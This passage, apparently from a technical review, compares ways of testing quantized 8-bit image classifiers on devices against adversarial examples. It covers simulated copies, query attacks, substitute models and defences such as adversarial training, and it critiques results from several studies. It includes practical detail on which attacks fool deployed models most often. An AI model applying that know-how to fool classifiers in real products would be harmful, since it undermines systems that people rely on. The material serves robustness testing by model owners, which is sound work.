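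Merged layers can also make the simulation's results differ from the device's. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using constants learned in training. Jacob and colleagues merge these constants into the weights before rounding, and the simulation has to follow the same order. For example, take a weight of 0.44, a normalization factor of 1.5 and a rounding step of 0.1. Merging first gives 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, while rounding first gives 0.4, which becomes 0.6 after normalization.

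Shortcuts between layers cause a similar problem. As *HAWQV3* (2020) explains, a simulation may add the two branches in floating point and round only the result. If each branch equals 1.4 quantization steps, the simulation rounds their sum of 2.8 to 3, while a program that rounds each branch before adding gets 2. *HAWQV3* compares the simulated and integer versions layer by layer, which is a good way to find where they first differ.

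Running the device's 8-bit file on a desktop computer doesn't necessarily remove these differences. Some desktop processors add pairs of products in a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. In an example from Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should equal 36,900, but the processor cuts it off at 32,767. The ARM processors they tested don't have this limit at this stage. *Automated Backend-Aware Post-Training Quantization* (2021) simulates this cut-off separately from rounding and from overflow in a layer's output.

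The tester should also compare the images that the two models receive. In one of Shin's tests, resizing and cropping the images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantization did.

### Three ways to attack the deployed model

The tester can attack a simulated copy, query the device directly, or train a substitute model. The table is based on 1,000 test images, 1,000 queries per image for the query attack, and 50,000 labelled examples for the substitute.

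| Method | What the tester needs | Device runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a simulated copy, then replay the images | weights, step sizes and network design | 1,000 | the copy may not match the device |
| Query the device | confidence scores or labels | about 1,000,000 | rounding can hide the effect of small changes |
| Train a substitute, attack it, then replay the images | labels, and images similar to the training data | 51,000 | the substitute may have different decision boundaries |

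With a simulated copy of the eight-bit model, the attack can run on a desktop computer, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding steps. The device only has to label the finished images, which are saved in its input format. The model's owner normally has everything needed to do this.

Query attacks can take a long time on slow chips. Huckelberry and colleagues estimated query times for a CIFAR-10 classifier on three microcontroller boards. The L-infinity Square Attack would take 9 to 68 hours for 1,000 images, while collecting 50,000 labels for a substitute model would take 0.5 to 3.4 hours, not counting the time to train it. If a desktop program reproduces the device's outputs exactly, the tester can send the queries to that program and use the device only to test the final images.

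Adversarial images usually fool a deployed model much more often when they are made on a close copy of it than on a separately trained substitute. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) made differentiable copies of nine phone classifiers, with accuracies within 1.4 percentage points of the originals. Using the basic iterative method with an L2 limit of 1.0, images made on the copies fooled the deployed models 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 2% to 41% for images made on substitutes.

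The study's best-known comparison is less useful to a tester. On an ImageNet classifier, attacks using the copy succeeded 89% of the time at an L2 limit of 0.01, compared with 10% for attacks using the substitute at a limit of 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.01 on a 224 by 224 colour image typically changes each value by less than a hundredth of an 8-bit level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the change.

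### Costa and Pinto's tests on microcontroller models

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto tested three small classifiers designed for microcontrollers. One classified CIFAR-10 images, one detected whether a person was in an image (from the Visual Wake Words dataset), and one identified diseases of coffee plants. They rounded each trained model's weights and activations to 16 bits and to 8 bits. The 8-bit versions lost at most 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

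They used ten attacks: six that need gradients, two that read confidence scores and two that read only labels. They ran the score and label attacks directly on the quantized models. For the gradient attacks, they generated adversarial images on the 32-bit model and then tested the quantized versions on those images. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Data | 32-bit, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, images from the 32-bit model |
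|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | CIFAR-10 | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| ZOO | Visual Wake Words | 54.0 | 84.0 | 64.0 |
| ZOO | coffee | 92.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Square, L2 | CIFAR-10 | 47.3 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square, L2 | Visual Wake Words | 45.3 | 64.6 | 51.7 |
| Square, L2 | coffee | 34.1 | 65.2 | 38.9 |
| Square, L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Square, L-infinity | Visual Wake Words | 37.6 | 86.0 | 67.7 |
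| Square, L-infinity | coffee | 59.4 | 78.7 | 59.9 |
| AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | not run | 9.8 |
| AutoAttack | Visual Wake Words | 1.3 | not run | 2.2 |
| AutoAttack | coffee | 6.0 | not run | 9.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | not run | 5.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | Visual Wake Words | 0.0 | not run | 3.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | coffee | 0.0 | not run | 3.3 |

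The 8-bit models did better than the 32-bit ones under every direct score-based attack, sometimes by more than 70 points. But in all nine cases, images made on the 32-bit model fooled the 8-bit model more often than the direct attack did, so the direct attacks had missed adversarial examples. Part of the reason may be that Costa and Pinto tuned the attacks on the 32-bit models and reused the settings on the quantized ones.

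The 16-bit results also suggest that the direct attacks were failing. The 16-bit CIFAR-10 model kept 72% accuracy under ZOO, although rounding to 16 bits should hardly move its decision boundaries. Even rounding this fine can hide the effect of the tiny input changes ZOO uses to estimate gradients.

Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision moves decision boundaries further from the images, citing the larger changes that label-only attacks needed at 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's average L2 distance was 0.19 at 32 bits and 1.38 at 8 bits. But L-infinity Carlini-Wagner images made on the 32-bit model reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 5.6% at an average distance of only 0.26. Most images therefore had much closer adversarial examples than the Boundary Attack found, so its distances depended more on how well it searched than on where the model's decision boundaries were.

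Their other evidence comes from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest L2 change. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit model classified 6.6% of DeepFool's images correctly, while the 8-bit model classified 78.4% correctly. The average L2 distance was 0.08, a typical change of about a third of a pixel level. Rounding the input to 8 bits would erase most of that change. This rounding can't explain why the 16-bit model kept 46% accuracy, but DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so even a small shift could make its images fail.

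On CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, *David and Goliath* reports a cosine similarity of zero between the gradients of the 32-bit models and those of their 8- and 16-bit versions. This is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. Rounding a trained network to 16 bits should leave its gradients almost unchanged, and AutoAttack images transferred nearly perfectly. A fault in the converted models used for this measurement seems more likely than unrelated gradients.

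### Defences at 8 bits

Costa and Pinto tested four defences that change the training and two that clean the input. For the training-based defences, they retrained the 32-bit model and then rounded it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 models on attack images made on the corresponding 32-bit model.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
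| Ordinary | 87.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6 | 65.7 | 5.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8 | 73.2 | 18.0 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3 | 72.3 | 19.0 |

Ensemble adversarial training trains on images made by attacking other models, and the Sinkhorn version uses a different loss to make the network respond more similarly to clean and attacked images. Distillation helped against AutoAttack but not Carlini-Wagner, so its apparent protection may come from misleading gradients or from AutoAttack making smaller changes to the images. PGD training seems to have given some real protection. The Carlini-Wagner attack had to change images by an average L2 distance of 0.66 to fool the PGD-trained 32-bit model, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary one, and more of the attack's images failed at 8 bits.

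The two input-cleaning defences worked well against small changes but less well against larger ones. One reduced the number of colour levels and smoothed the image, and the other used a second neural network to remove noise. Costa and Pinto reused images made against the undefended models, so these results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who takes them into account.

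### Attacks from a substitute model

Huckelberry and colleagues trained substitutes for two 8-bit classifiers from the same benchmark suite, one for CIFAR-10 and one for Visual Wake Words. They collected the target classifier's labels for 50,000 images and used them to fine-tune larger networks already trained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 substitutes agreed with the target on 82.7% and 83.8% of images, and the Visual Wake Words substitutes on 79.4% and 82.1%. The Visual Wake Words figures are less impressive than they look because that task has only two classes, so two random guesses would agree half the time.

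They then ran FGSM and PGD on the substitute models to make adversarial images from 1,000 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The PGD images cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The table compares the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, with those from the query attacks in *David and Goliath*.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | CIFAR-10, 32-bit | Visual Wake Words, 8-bit | Visual Wake Words, 32-bit |
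|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from substitute | 47.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| FGSM from substitute | 35.3 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Square, L2 | 19.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| Square, L-infinity | 5.2 | 82.2 | 5.0 | 53.7 |
| Boundary | 81.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GeoDA | 74.5 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, PGD from the substitute beat the best score-based attack by nearly 28 points. The comparison is uneven because the copied results come from models with different clean accuracies, and the L-infinity Square Attack changed pixel values by only about 0.01, a third of what PGD was allowed. The L2 version changed single pixel values by up to 0.22, but its average L2 distance was only 0.75. PGD's limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74.

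Huckelberry and colleagues' substitute attack worked about equally well on eight-bit and 32-bit models, and with 1,000 images the differences of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance. It did worse than the score-based attacks on the 32-bit models because those attacks worked much better there than at eight bits. Huckelberry and colleagues take this gap as evidence that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but their results don't support that conclusion.

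Their other conclusion, that earlier attacks made quantized models look safer than they were, is better supported. The transferred images in *David and Goliath* show this for ZOO and the Square Attack without any change of attack method. But it doesn't hold for every conventional attack, since the two label-only attacks caused larger drops on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model than the substitute did.

The substitute attack worked poorly on Visual Wake Words, more likely because the substitutes were inaccurate than because the task has only two classes. The substitutes were at most 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class model has a simpler boundary, so an attack has to push images further to cross it. However, AutoAttack images from a 32-bit model reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit model for the same task to 2.2%.

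### The baseline available to the owner

A company testing its own product has the original 32-bit model and can compute that model's gradients directly, so it doesn't need to train a substitute from labels. Huckelberry and colleagues did not run attacks computed from the 32-bit model as a baseline, and their comparison leaves out the gradient attacks that Costa and Pinto had already transferred from 32-bit models to 8-bit ones.

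Those results suggest that testing with the substitute greatly underestimates what an attack can do. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack images made with the 32-bit model reduced accuracy to 9.8%, with pixel changes below 0.005. The substitute's PGD images reduced it only to 38.0%, although the limit on pixel changes was about six times as large. The two studies trained separate networks, so the exact gap is uncertain, but an owner who relied on the substitute alone could greatly overestimate the product's robustness.

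Neither study attacked a simulated 8-bit model using the straight-through estimator. Costa and Pinto rule this out because their number format uses different scales in different parts of the network, but it should still be possible, since a simulation can use a separate step size for each set of weights or activations. The attack may add little at 8 bits if the gradients are very close to the 32-bit ones, but the owner can easily check. The most useful comparison would be to run the same PGD attack, with the same limit and images, on the 32-bit original, the simulated 8-bit copy and the trained substitute, then replay all three sets of adversarial images on the device.
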